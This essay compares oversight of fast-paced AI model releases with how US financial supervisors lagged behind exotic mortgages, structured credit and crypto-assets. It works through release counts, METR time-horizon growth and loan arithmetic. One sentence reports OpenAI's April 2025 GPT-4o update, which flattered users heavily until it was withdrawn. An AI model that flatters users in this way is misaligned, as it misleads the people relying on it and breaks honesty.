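# Supervising rapidly released AI models: lessons from the spread of new financial products

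## The comparison between new financial products and AI model releases

Supervisors are the public officials who oversee many of the firms that sell financial products. Exotic mortgages and structured credit spread faster than supervisors responded in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, and the same happened with crypto-assets from 2017 onward. AI developers now release new models every few weeks, and since 2023 a number of regulators, academics and business people have proposed that governments oversee AI with methods from finance. Whether that is good advice depends on why financial supervisors were late and whether the same cause applies to AI.

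### What a financial supervisor does

Banks take deposits and lend them out, and the risks of doing so can ruin them and their customers. In a short public guide, *About Bank Supervision*, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, compares its examiners to referees, who oversee a game without playing in it. Examiners assess the risks a bank takes and whether it has the money and management to handle them, and they require changes if it does not, but they do not run the bank.

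Rule-making, supervision and enforcement are different jobs, though in US banking one agency often does all three. Rule-making comes first. The Federal Reserve's *Supervising and Regulating Financial Institutions and Activities* describes the steps: Congress passes a law, the agency drafts detailed rules to carry it out, the public comments on the draft, and the agency issues a final version and explains its reasons.

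Supervision is continuing oversight of firms by officials who can demand information and order changes. Examiners inspect small US banks every 12 to 18 months, while full-time teams watch the largest banks all year. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Understanding the Fed* (2025), examiners tell a bank beforehand which documents they want and whom they will interview, then describe any problems in a confidential report. The bank must fix the problems, and the examiners must check that it did. Examiners also score the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on matters such as its capital, loan quality and management. The Federal Reserve argues that supervision is needed in addition to rules because no set of rules can anticipate every risk.

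Agencies turn to enforcement when a bank does not fix a problem, or when the problem is too serious to handle informally. An agency can order a bank to stop a practice, make it repay people it harmed, remove an executive or impose a fine, and the courts will back the order. The Federal Reserve publishes its formal orders, but examination reports stay secret. Outsiders therefore see a good deal of enforcement but very little supervision, and much of what they know about supervisory failures comes from inquiries after a bank collapses.

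How early a supervisor may object is disputed. The international minimum standards for bank supervisors, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), encourage early intervention, but two US agencies have recently moved the other way. Under a joint rule that the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises, an examiner may issue a formal finding only if the bank has broken a banking law, or if a practice is imprudent and has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to. The test for enforcement against an "unsafe or unsound practice" is stricter, requiring that harm has happened or is likely. Lesser concerns become "supervisory observations", which the bank is free to ignore. The agencies want examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of paperwork, but the rule may leave them less room to act on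 a new product whose losses have yet to appear.

The same distinction between rule-making and supervision applies to AI. Passing a statute on AI is rule-making. Supervising an AI developer would mean officials had a continuing right to question it and order changes, including for problems that nobody foresaw when the statute passed.

### Three waves of new products

**Exotic mortgages, about 2003 to 2007.** These home loans let borrowers put off repaying principal, and sometimes part of the interest. With an "option ARM", a type of adjustable-rate loan, borrowers could choose payments so low that their debt grew every month, according to the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis. This worked while house prices rose, because owners in difficulty could refinance or sell. Prices began to fall in 2006, defaults followed, and many specialist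 lenders failed or stopped lending during 2007. By the time the commission reported, about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure, across all types of mortgage.

**Structured credit, about 2002 to 2007.** Banks pooled thousands of loans and sold investors claims on the payments, a practice called securitisation. They divided each pool into slices called tranches, with the bottom tranche taking losses first and the top tranche last. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, was made the same way from bonds or from tranches of other pools. Credit rating agencies, private firms that judge how likely a borrower is to default, gave much of the resulting debt a top grade. When mortgage defaults rose in 2007, the agencies cut many of those grades at once and investors stopped buying. Banks that had kept the supposedly safest tranches suffered large losses. In September 2008 the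 investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the insurer AIG needed a government rescue.

**Crypto-assets, 2017 onward.** These are digital tokens whose ownership is recorded on a shared electronic ledger instead of in a bank's books. Bitcoin dates from 2009, but a wide public began buying in the price boom of 2017, when start-ups also raised money by selling their own tokens. Stablecoins, tokens that promise a steady value (usually one dollar), grew quickly after that. In May 2022 the stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed, and that November the large exchange FTX went bankrupt. In 2025 Erik Thedéen, who chairs the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the body that sets international standards for banks, told the Financial Times that the committee's crypto rules needed rework. Attention had moved from bitcoin to stablecoins since the committee proposed the rules, cryptonewz (2025) reported.

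### What counts as an AI model release

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer adjusts by training the model on text and other data. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called "frontier" models. The simplest kind of release is a new model, such as Gemini 4 Neon, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026.

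A release can also be a smaller, cheaper or more specialised variant of an existing model. On 21 July 2026 Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026). Even a single model comes in several forms. Neon has four "effort" settings, which control how much work it puts into a task. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that it scored 33.4% on a test of visual reasoning at the second-highest setting and 28.0% at the highest. Someone who tests one setting therefore can't assume that higher settings will do better and lower ones worse.

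A developer can often change an AI model that is already in use, whereas a mortgage keeps the terms the borrower signed. Most developers run their models on computers they control, and customers reach them over the internet, so the developer can retrain a model slightly or rewrite its standing instructions without the customer doing anything. In April 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, updated its GPT-4o model, which began to flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. Open-weight models pose the opposite difficulty, because anyone can download and alter their trained parameters and the developer cannot recall them.

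A release also does not always happen on one date. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the request of the US government, and opened it to the public on 9 July 2026.

### The pace in 2026

Counts of model releases depend on which models are included, but they show the same trend. Segreto's personal newsletter, *The Release Clock*, counted flagship models from seven leading developers: 8 in 2023 (starting in March), 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026, or about one every eight days in that last period. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, counted 14 flagships from OpenAI and Anthropic and at least 28 from ten Chinese developers between 1 January and 22 September, or about one every six days overall.

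Google has made speed an explicit aim. In July its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke of "releasing models almost at a monthly cadence" (9to5Google, 2026). Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) reported that Google had released two models in its cheaper Flash line three weeks apart. Google repeated that three-week gap in September, bringing the total to four Flash models in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The table lists some of the year's releases.

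| Date in 2026 | Developer | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 新智元 |
| 9 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, to the public | Hiscott and colleagues |
| 21 July | Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash Cyber | Constellation Research |
| 24 July | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 新智元 |
| 13 August | Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Axios |
| 2 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Shao |
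| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 新智元 |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 新智元 |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 新智元 |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | Artificial Analysis |

These numbers make the pace look faster than it is in one respect, because many releases are small steps. Neon scored one point higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' overall index, and its main attraction was a lower price. Large models can also be slow to arrive. Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but had still not shipped it in early September, after discarding internal candidates that improved too little on Flash, according to press reports that Shao cites.

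But a small improvement can matter a great deal. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, describes two models from November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, as incremental improvements that nonetheless took coding agents (programs that write and run code by themselves) from often making mistakes to being dependable enough for daily work. If that is right, a supervisor could not safely approve minor releases with little scrutiny and concentrate on major ones.

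Customers also switch models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports that the half-life of a model in use was six weeks in data from Vercel, a company that hosts software for web developers. Most of the traffic ran on models less than two months old. Vercel's customers probably switch more readily than a hospital or a ministry would, so the figure likely reflects the fast end of the market. At the rate of early 2026, Segreto's seven developers would release about 46 flagship models between one annual bank examination and the next.

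The pace may well rise further, because developers now use AI to build AI. According to an Anthropic report cited by 新智元, Claude could lead under 1% of the company's AI research and development by itself in February 2026 and 26% in August.

### Who draws the comparison

The best-known advocate is Pablo Hernández de Cos, who in January 2024 was governor of the Bank of Spain and chair of the Basel Committee. He told the Financial Times that badly managed AI could change the course of history for the worse, and that countries could not solve the problem separately. He cited finance as an example of successful cooperation, and *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation* (Prakash, 2024) quotes him as saying "we can to a certain extent leverage from this experience". The trade press presented this as a call to use financial regulation as a "blueprint", the word used by Retail Banker International.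 His request was narrower. He wanted governments to coordinate on AI as they do on financial stability, and in the passages Prakash quotes he did not propose that examiners visit AI companies. He now runs the BIS, and MLex's *Early supervisory intervention is key to heading off bank failures* reports that, as its head, he has called early intervention by supervisors essential to preventing bank failures like those of 2023.

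*Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, an August 2023 essay in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, calls for outside oversight in addition to self-regulation. It proposes bank-style "lines of defence" inside each company, with experts who have independent authority to judge whether a use of AI is appropriate. It also suggests mandatory stress tests for the largest firms. In banking, these tests estimate whether a bank would survive a severe downturn.

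The INSEAD paper also argues that finance is too slow to copy outright. It puts finance's quickest response at 30 days and calls for a response within one day to a serious AI emergency. The 30 days comes from a rule that large banks must hold enough ready money to last a month while governments coordinate, so it measures how long a bank can hold out and is little guide to how fast officials can move. In March 2023, US authorities closed Silicon Valley Bank two days after it announced heavy losses. Supervisors can act very quickly once a crisis is plain to everyone, but they have lost time in the months and years before that.

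Researchers in AI governance tend to borrow single tools from finance. In 2022, for instance, Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies adopt the "three lines of defence" used in banks, which separate the staff who take risks, the staff who monitor them, and the internal auditors who check both. Some business people go further. Wilson Chan, head of the data company Permutable AI, told the news site Verdict, in an article that Retail Banker International carried, that AI needs a central authority to set standards and ensure compliance. Others in the article doubt that the comparison fits at all, mainly because anyone can download an open-weight model.

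Most of these proposals treat finance as a source of working methods and include little about when those methods failed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission examined such failures at length, and six of its ten members concluded that regulators had "ample power in many arenas" and chose not to use it. The commission's report found that agencies also lacked a clear understanding of a financial system that had changed, partly because key markets were so opaque. Crypto-assets suggest that supervision can fail for another reason, since many of the firms selling them fell outside any supervisor's authority.

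These explanations call for different remedies. If supervisors were late because they could not see what was happening, then AI developers should have to disclose more, and sooner. If the law gave them no authority, legislatures have to give AI supervisors that authority. If they had both the facts and the authority and still held back, a new AI supervisor with excellent information and wide powers could also act too late.

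## Supervisory lag: what it is and how to measure it

Supervisory lag is the time between a new product starting to spread and a supervisor's action on it taking effect. In that time the supervisor has to notice the product, decide to act, obtain the legal power if it has none, and put the measure into effect. Missing information, missing authority and reluctance to act can each cause delay, but at different stages.

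### The four parts of the delay

Noticing a new product is hard because it rarely has a clear first day. Lenders had sold option ARMs on a small scale since the 1980s, so the lag should be measured from when sales took off. Officials also need data that separate the new product from others. GAO's *Nonprime Mortgages* (2010), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, examined data on subprime loans, which went to people with blemished credit records, and Alt-A loans, which went to people with better records but had risky features, such as little proof of income. Three years after this market shrank, most of the data sources still did not cover all of it, and none showed which borrowers were buying a first home. GAO noted the question of whether better data would have made regulators faster, but did not settle it.

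The deciding stage ends when officials settle on a particular measure. They may spend the time collecting evidence, negotiating with other agencies or hoping the trouble passes. How long they take is separate from whether they read the warning signs correctly.

Obtaining legal power may take no time, since a bank examiner who finds reckless lending at a supervised bank can already object to it. If the seller is outside the regulatory perimeter, the set of firms a supervisor has legal power over, getting that power can take years because the law has to change.

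Putting a measure into effect includes drafting it, taking public comments and giving firms time to comply. A new lending standard applies only to new loans. A measure against an open-weight AI model may never take full effect, since people keep the copies they have downloaded.

These parts can overlap. A legislature may start work on a bill while officials are still arguing about the evidence, so the sum of the four parts can exceed the total lag. Separating them is useful mainly because a remedy for one part, such as more disclosure, may not shorten the others.

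### Arbitrage, capture and forbearance

Lag is a length of time. People confuse it with three other terms, which describe what firms or officials do, because any of those actions can make the lag longer.

Regulatory arbitrage means redesigning or relocating a product so that a stricter rule no longer applies to it. The economist Edward Kane gives an example in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (2012). The US government insures bank deposits only up to a limit for each customer at each bank. A network called CDARS took deposits above the limit, divided them into pieces below it, and swapped the pieces among its member banks. A single customer could insure as much as $50 million this way, and more than 3,000 institutions had joined. In Kane's view, the limit had stopped protecting the taxpayer, even though it was in force the whole time and nobody had been late in applying it.

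Capture means that the supervisor serves the industry. In 1987 examiners in San Francisco recommended that the government take over Lincoln Savings, a California lender. Its owner, Charles Keating, had enlisted five US senators to intervene and accused the examiners of bias. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised such lenders, then took the case away from the San Francisco office. Lincoln stayed open until 1989, and its failure cost taxpayers more than $2 billion.

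Forbearance means that the supervisor knows of a problem and waits. In the early 1980s, high interest rates had left many US savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, insolvent. The same board knew this but let them keep operating, and twice lowered the amount of capital they had to hold, hoping that interest rates would fall and make them solvent again.

Anyone with the right dates can measure lag, but telling capture from forbearance requires evidence of officials' reasons. Outsiders seldom have that evidence because examination reports are secret. Even an honest, attentive supervisor whose rules nobody is trying to avoid will have some lag.

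### Kane, Collingridge and Marchant on why rules trail products

Kane's explanation is an endless cycle he calls the "regulatory dialectic". A regulator imposes a rule, and firms that find it costly quickly lobby to soften it and look for legal ways around it. The regulator then writes a new rule, which usually takes a long time, and the firms respond in the same way.

Interest on deposits followed this pattern. US rules capped the rates banks could pay savers. When inflation rose in the 1970s, money-market funds, which the cap did not cover, offered higher rates and drew savings away from banks. Congress began to phase out the cap only in 1980.

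Kane (1981) argues in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* that bank managers adapt more efficiently than the managers of the agencies that oversee them. He also proposed that this gap widens when the world changes faster and the future becomes harder to predict, because firms then respond sooner and regulators later. This would make AI supervision harder, but Kane offered it as a hypothesis to explain US banking in the 1960s and 1970s, not as a general law.

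Kane's later paper gives reasons why officials are slow. They hesitate to close a loophole until they have seen its effects. Unlike a parent whose child has cleverly got round a rule, a government generally can't punish a firm that kept to the letter of the law. Authorities are also reluctant to take away a product that many people use, and Kane compares a product's high volume to a squatter's right.

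International rules on bank capital require a bank to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, in proportion to official "risk weights" for each type of asset. The weights were crude, so a safe loan and a risky one could carry the same weight. A bank could therefore sell its safest loans and look better protected against losses, while keeping most of the risk.

Control can come late even if no firm is avoiding it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the reason in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

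Genus and Stirling complain that researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, including his remedies. He wanted societies to choose technologies that they could correct later, which meant keeping several options open and favouring systems with many small units over those with a few enormous ones. A comparable precaution for AI would be to keep older models available, so that customers can fall back on them if a supervisor withdraws a new one. Waiting may not produce the evidence, either. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats the tension between knowledge and control as deeper than Collingridge described. It points to a rival formulation by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that makes the uncertainty explicit.

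Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, puts more of the blame on legal institutions. He calls the difficulty the "pacing problem", and ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) quotes his definition: "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant describes legislatures as gridlocked, regulation as ossified and courts as notoriously slow. Some problems therefore fall under obsolete rules, while others get no meaningful oversight. In his introduction to the same book, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, Andrew Askland makes a related point about privacy, that officials write rules for a snapshot of a technology, which has changed by the time the rules apply.

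The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma*, calls the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem" with more stress on its social causes. The two overlap a lot, but if a legislature could pass a well-drafted law within a week, most of what Marchant worries about would disappear and Collingridge's dilemma would remain, because a quick law on a young technology would still rest on thin evidence. Kane's cycle would also remain, because firms would start redesigning their products as soon as the law took effect.

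The remedies differ accordingly. Marchant wants new legal tools, which would mainly shorten the time regulators need to obtain power. Collingridge wants technologies that are easy to correct, so that a late decision does less harm. Kane expects regulators always to be behind and wants more disclosure from firms, including regular reports on how much taxpayers stand to lose if a protected bank fails.

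### How much a product grows during the lag

The same delay does more harm when a product spreads faster. If a market doubles every D months and the lag is L months, the market grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before the supervisor's action takes effect. A lag equal to the doubling time lets the market double, and a lag twice as long lets it quadruple.

US lenders made about $125 billion of nonprime mortgages in 2000 and about $1 trillion in 2006, according to GAO. That is an eightfold rise, or three doublings in six years, so the doubling time D was about 24 months.

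AI has no measure equivalent to dollars lent. The best-known measure of its growth comes from METR, a nonprofit that gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which the model should succeed half the time. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

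In November 2026 METR estimated that this measure was doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR's original data had shown it doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). The table applies the formula to all three rates.

| Lag | Nonprime lending (doubles every 24 months) | AI time horizon (every 3.6 months) | AI time horizon (every 7 months) |
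|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 months | 1.3 times | 7 times | 2.7 times |
| 24 months | 2 times | about 100 times | 11 times |

US agencies took about ten months to finalize the draft of their 2006 guidance on exotic mortgages. During a lag of that length, nonprime lending would grow by a third, but the AI time horizon would grow sevenfold. To limit the time horizon's growth to a third, a supervisor would have to complete all four parts of the process in about six weeks.

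Measurement alone takes some of those six weeks. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a new model and can publish the result much later. It lacks the capacity to test every release, and in 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published time horizon. A supervisor that relied on METR would sometimes be waiting for a measurement that had not been started.

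### How far to trust these figures

The mortgage figure partly reflects a general boom in mortgages, since total mortgage lending nearly tripled over the same six years. As a share of all new lending, nonprime rose from 12% to 34%, which implies a doubling time of about four years. At that rate, nonprime's share would grow by a factor of only 1.4 during a two-year lag.

Nonprime is also a much broader category than exotic mortgages. By GAO's count, option ARMs made up 17% of Alt-A loans between 2000 and 2007, or roughly 6% of all nonprime loans, and they may have spread at a different speed than nonprime loans overall. Growth also stops eventually. The nonprime market contracted sharply in mid-2007, so a projection of another doubling from 2006 would have been badly wrong.

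The yearly totals also leave out the loans that people already have, which makes them less useful than they look. If lending doubles every two years, about half of all loans ever made will be less than two years old. A two-year lag therefore roughly doubles the number of loans made before a standard for new lending takes effect.

For AI, small errors in the doubling time have large effects on estimated growth over the lag. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a 10% error in the 3.6-month figure would put growth over a two-year lag between about 67 and 170 times. The time horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This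 does not affect the formula, which uses only the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler also warns that the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but no one can test this with METR's published data.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An increase of "about 100 times" therefore does not correspond to a fixed amount of progress.

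The rate may also be lower for tasks without checkable answers. Epoch AI, a research group, found AI progress accelerating on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. METR's November tests included some work of this kind, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs good enough, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

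Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing horizons projected from METR's chart with data on how AI performs on employees' real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. If Naam is right, then for everyday work D is longer and the factor of 100 is too high. The fast rate could still be the right one for a supervisor worried about AI that writes software or breaks into computers, since METR's tasks come largely from those fields.

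A bigger limitation is that a time horizon measures capability, not harm or exposure (how many people and firms would suffer if something went wrong). Dollars lent come closer to measuring exposure, because a lender or investor can lose each of those dollars. If the AI time horizon grows 100 times, models can do tasks that take people 100 times as long, but they don't necessarily have 100 times as many users or do 100 times the damage.

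Harm might rise much more slowly than capability, or it might jump. For example, a slight improvement could let a model break into a power company's network and do a lot of damage, when the previous model narrowly failed and did none. The amount of work that people hand over to AI would be a closer match for mortgage lending than capability is. It could also grow quickly, given how soon software developers switch to new models, but a supervisor would need usage data from the AI companies to measure it. For now, the formula supports the modest claim that a delay supervisors could tolerate with mortgages allows far more change in AI.

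### Waiting on purpose

Some supervisors wait because they do not yet know enough to act, as American bank supervisors are now doing with banks' use of AI. In June 2026 The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were asking banks how they used AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, but were not restricting particular uses. The agencies also planned a formal request for information. People familiar with the discussions worried that AI was changing so fast that formal guidance could soon be out of date.

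Such a wait counts as lag because the product keeps spreading whatever the reason for the delay, so lag does not imply negligence. Asking questions does not end the lag, since the product stays the same, but it helps officials notice trouble and may shorten the later stages.

Forbearance means not acting on a known problem, as when officials let insolvent savings and loan associations carry on. A supervisor who is still collecting evidence does not know whether there is a problem, but waiting can become forbearance if the evidence arrives and the supervisor still does not act. It would help if supervisors wrote down in advance what finding would make them act and when they would next review the matter, because otherwise outsiders have little chance of telling the two apart.

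The growth formula gives a rough estimate of how much a product spreads while a supervisor studies it. During six months of study, a market that doubles every two years grows by about a fifth, while one that doubles every 3.6 months more than triples. So the argument for waiting is weaker for AI than for mortgages, unless the supervisor learns quickly or can easily reverse the product's spread later. The formula leaves out what people lose when a supervisor acts too soon and restricts a product that would have turned out to be harmless.

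The definition fails when a supervisor studies a product, finds it harmless and leaves it alone. No action ever takes effect, so the lag never ends, even though the supervisor wasn't slow. Lag is therefore a sensible measure only for products on which supervisors eventually acted, and those are mostly products that went wrong. Exotic mortgages, structured credit and crypto-assets all belong to this group. Their histories can show where supervisors lost time, but not how often waiting was the right decision.

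## Powers held but not used in time: exotic mortgages

US officials already had the legal power to act on exotic mortgages. Federal agencies supervised many of the largest sellers, and since 1994 the Federal Reserve had been able to ban abusive practices by any US mortgage lender. It first used that power broadly in July 2008, when lenders had almost stopped making the loans. Most of the delay came while officials were deciding what to do.

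### How the loans work

An ordinary US mortgage has equal monthly payments for 30 years. Each payment covers that month's interest and repays some of the principal. On a $400,000 loan at 7%, the payment is about $2,661.

The borrower on an interest-only loan pays no principal for a period, typically the first 3 to 10 years. The same borrower would pay $2,333 a month during that period, then have to repay the full $400,000 over the remaining years. The monthly payment would rise to about $2,827 after five interest-only years, or about $3,101 after ten.

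The option adjustable-rate mortgage, or option ARM, allows much lower payments at first. GAO's *Alternative Mortgage Products* (2006) describes the four amounts a borrower could typically choose from each month: enough to pay off the loan in 30 years, enough to pay it off in 15, the interest alone, or a minimum that did not cover the interest. Lenders calculated the first year's minimum from a "teaser" rate, often 1%, but charged that rate on the debt for only the first month. They added unpaid interest to the debt. This could continue for five years, or until the debt reached a cap, often 110% of the original loan. The lender then recalculated the payment to pay off the whole debt in the time remaining.

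Suppose someone borrows $400,000 over 30 years at 7%, and the lender sets the minimum payment as if the rate were 1%. For simplicity, the payment stays the same until the debt reaches the cap. The standard formula for a payment that clears a debt P in n months, at a monthly interest rate r, is:

payment = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

With r at one-twelfth of 1% and n at 360, the payment is about $1,287. But the loan really costs 7%, so the first month's interest is $400,000 × 0.07 ÷ 12, or $2,333. The borrower is $1,047 short, and that sum joins the debt. The lender charges interest on it from then on, so the shortfall grows every month. After k months the debt is:

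$400,000 + $1,047 × ((1 + i)^k − 1) ÷ i, where i = 0.07 ÷ 12

The debt passes $440,000, the 110% cap, in the 35th month. Repaying it over the remaining 325 months takes about $3,020 a month, so the payment more than doubles in one month. The new payment is also about $360 higher than the ordinary loan's payment would have been from the start.

The date of the jump depends heavily on interest rates. At 8% the debt would reach the cap in the 27th month, and at 6% in the 50th. At 5% it would not reach the cap within five years, so the jump would come at the five-year mark. Lenders usually raised the minimum payment by up to 7.5% a year, but at 7% interest this would delay the jump by only about four months. GAO analyzed a similar loan from April 2004, when rates were lower, and assumed that rates would rise. In its example, the minimum payment rose from $1,287 in the first year to $1,718 in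 the fifth, then jumped to $2,931 in the sixth, when the borrower owed $433,446.

Lenders first designed these loans for wealthy borrowers who wanted to invest their money elsewhere. The loans also suited people with irregular earnings, who could pay little in a lean month and more in a good one.

A risky option ARM can look healthy for years, because a borrower who could never afford $3,020 may have no trouble paying $1,287. In September 2006 federal officials and industry representatives told GAO that it was too soon to know how many borrowers would default, since most of the loans made between 2003 and 2005 had not yet reached the jump in payments. A supervisor who waited for defaults before acting would therefore allow several more years of lending. The calculation above needs only the loan's terms, which were known on the day the borrower signed.

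### How fast they spread, and who sold them

Exotic mortgages rose from under 10% of new US home lending in 2003 to about 30% in 2005, according to GAO. In 2005 alone, lenders made $400 billion of interest-only adjustable loans and $175 billion of option ARMs. House prices were rising quickly, especially on the coasts, and lenders had begun to market the loans as a way to buy a house the borrower could not otherwise afford.

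*The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, gives a lower share, based on figures from a trade publication. Interest-only loans and option ARMs together made up 7% of new lending in 2004, 23% in 2005, 27% in 2006, 25% in 2007 and 7% in 2008. In both counts, the share at least tripled within two years.

Six large lenders made 46% of all interest-only loans and option ARMs in the first nine months of 2005. Federal agencies supervised all six and could already inspect them and demand changes. The rest of the market was harder to supervise. Independent mortgage companies, which are neither banks nor owned by banks, made about 30% of all US mortgages between 2004 and 2006 and about half of the higher-priced ones, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff. State governments licensed these companies and sometimes examined them. The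 Federal Trade Commission could sue them under federal consumer law but did not supervise them.

### What the agencies did, and when

The table counts from the end of 2003, roughly when the loans began to spread quickly.

| Date | Step | Months since end of 2003 | Part of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Congress gives the Federal Reserve power to ban abusive mortgage practices | Before the spread | Obtaining power |
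| December 2005 | Five federal agencies propose guidance on exotic mortgages | 24 | End of noticing and deciding, for banks |
| Autumn 2006 | The agencies issue the final guidance | 33 | Putting into effect |
| December 2007 | The Federal Reserve proposes a broad rule under the 1994 power | 48 | End of deciding, for all lenders |
| July 2008 | The Federal Reserve adopts the rule | 55 | Putting into effect |
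| October 2009 | Most of the rule takes effect | 69 | Putting into effect |

The 1994 Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act required the Federal Reserve to prohibit mortgage practices that it found unfair or deceptive. It also set special protections for very expensive loans. In December 2001 the Federal Reserve widened those protections by lowering the levels of interest and fees that triggered them. According to the inquiry commission's 2011 report, Federal Reserve economists had expected the change to cover as much as 38% of subprime loans. But lenders altered their terms to stay below the triggers, and by late 2005 it was clear that the rules would cover about 1%. The Federal Reserve knew about this regulatory arbitrage more than two years before it proposed replacement rules.

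The Federal Reserve's general counsel told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that staff had hesitated because they could not list every bad practice in advance and worried that a broad ban would stop honest lending along with the abuses. That worry is reasonable for a rule that bans specific loan features, since an option ARM could be sensible for one customer and ruinous for another. But a rule can require lenders to check that the borrower is able to repay, without banning any features. The Federal Reserve adopted such a rule in 2008, for higher-priced loans only, and Congress later extended the requirement to nearly all mortgages.

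The bank agencies had already drafted much the same test. Their December 2005 proposal asked banks to check that a borrower could manage the full payment at the loan's real interest rate, and to avoid loans that the borrower could repay only by selling the house or refinancing. It also asked banks to explain the payment jump plainly while borrowers were still comparing loans. The agencies did not want to stop the loans, but according to GAO, they said they would require banks that managed the risks badly to fix the problems.

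Some lenders called the draft too prescriptive and warned that it would leave borrowers with fewer choices. Consumer groups complained that guidance is only advice, so a bank that ignored it faced no set penalty and a harmed customer could not rely on it in court. Both sides pointed out that the draft did not apply to independent lenders and brokers. Banks expected to lose business to them, and consumer groups expected borrowers to go unprotected.

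Some lenders suggested putting the same standards into Regulation Z, the Federal Reserve's rulebook on consumer lending, because it bound the whole industry. The 2008 rule amended Regulation Z. The bank agencies acting together could not bind independent lenders, but the Federal Reserve could have done so at any time since 1994. State regulators filled part of the gap in late 2006 with parallel guidance, which each state then had to adopt.

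It's hard to say how much the guidance achieved. According to the commission staff's figures, option ARMs fell from 9% of new lending in 2006 to 5% in 2007, while interest-only loans rose from 18% to 20%. House prices were already falling and investors were becoming less willing to buy risky mortgages, so supervisors may have had little to do with the drop in option ARMs. The market certainly caused the collapse in 2008, since the Federal Reserve's new rule had not yet taken effect.

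One measure, a Federal Reserve revision of its mortgage disclosure requirements, never took effect. GAO examined the written disclosures that lenders gave to borrowers and found that most did not clearly explain the payment jump. Three of the five option ARM disclosures omitted how soon rising rates could push the debt to its cap. GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve rewrite its requirements, and the Federal Reserve replied that it would first test new forms on consumers. It proposed new rules in July 2009, but announced in February 2011 that it did not expect to finish them because responsibility was about to pass to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. GAO marked its recommendation as implemented because the Federal Reserve had proposed a rule.

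### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, a Seattle lender with about $300 billion in assets, was one of the largest sellers of option ARMs. Its main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings banks, or thrifts. Congress had created the OTS in 1989 to replace the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which had taken the Lincoln Savings case away from its own examiners.

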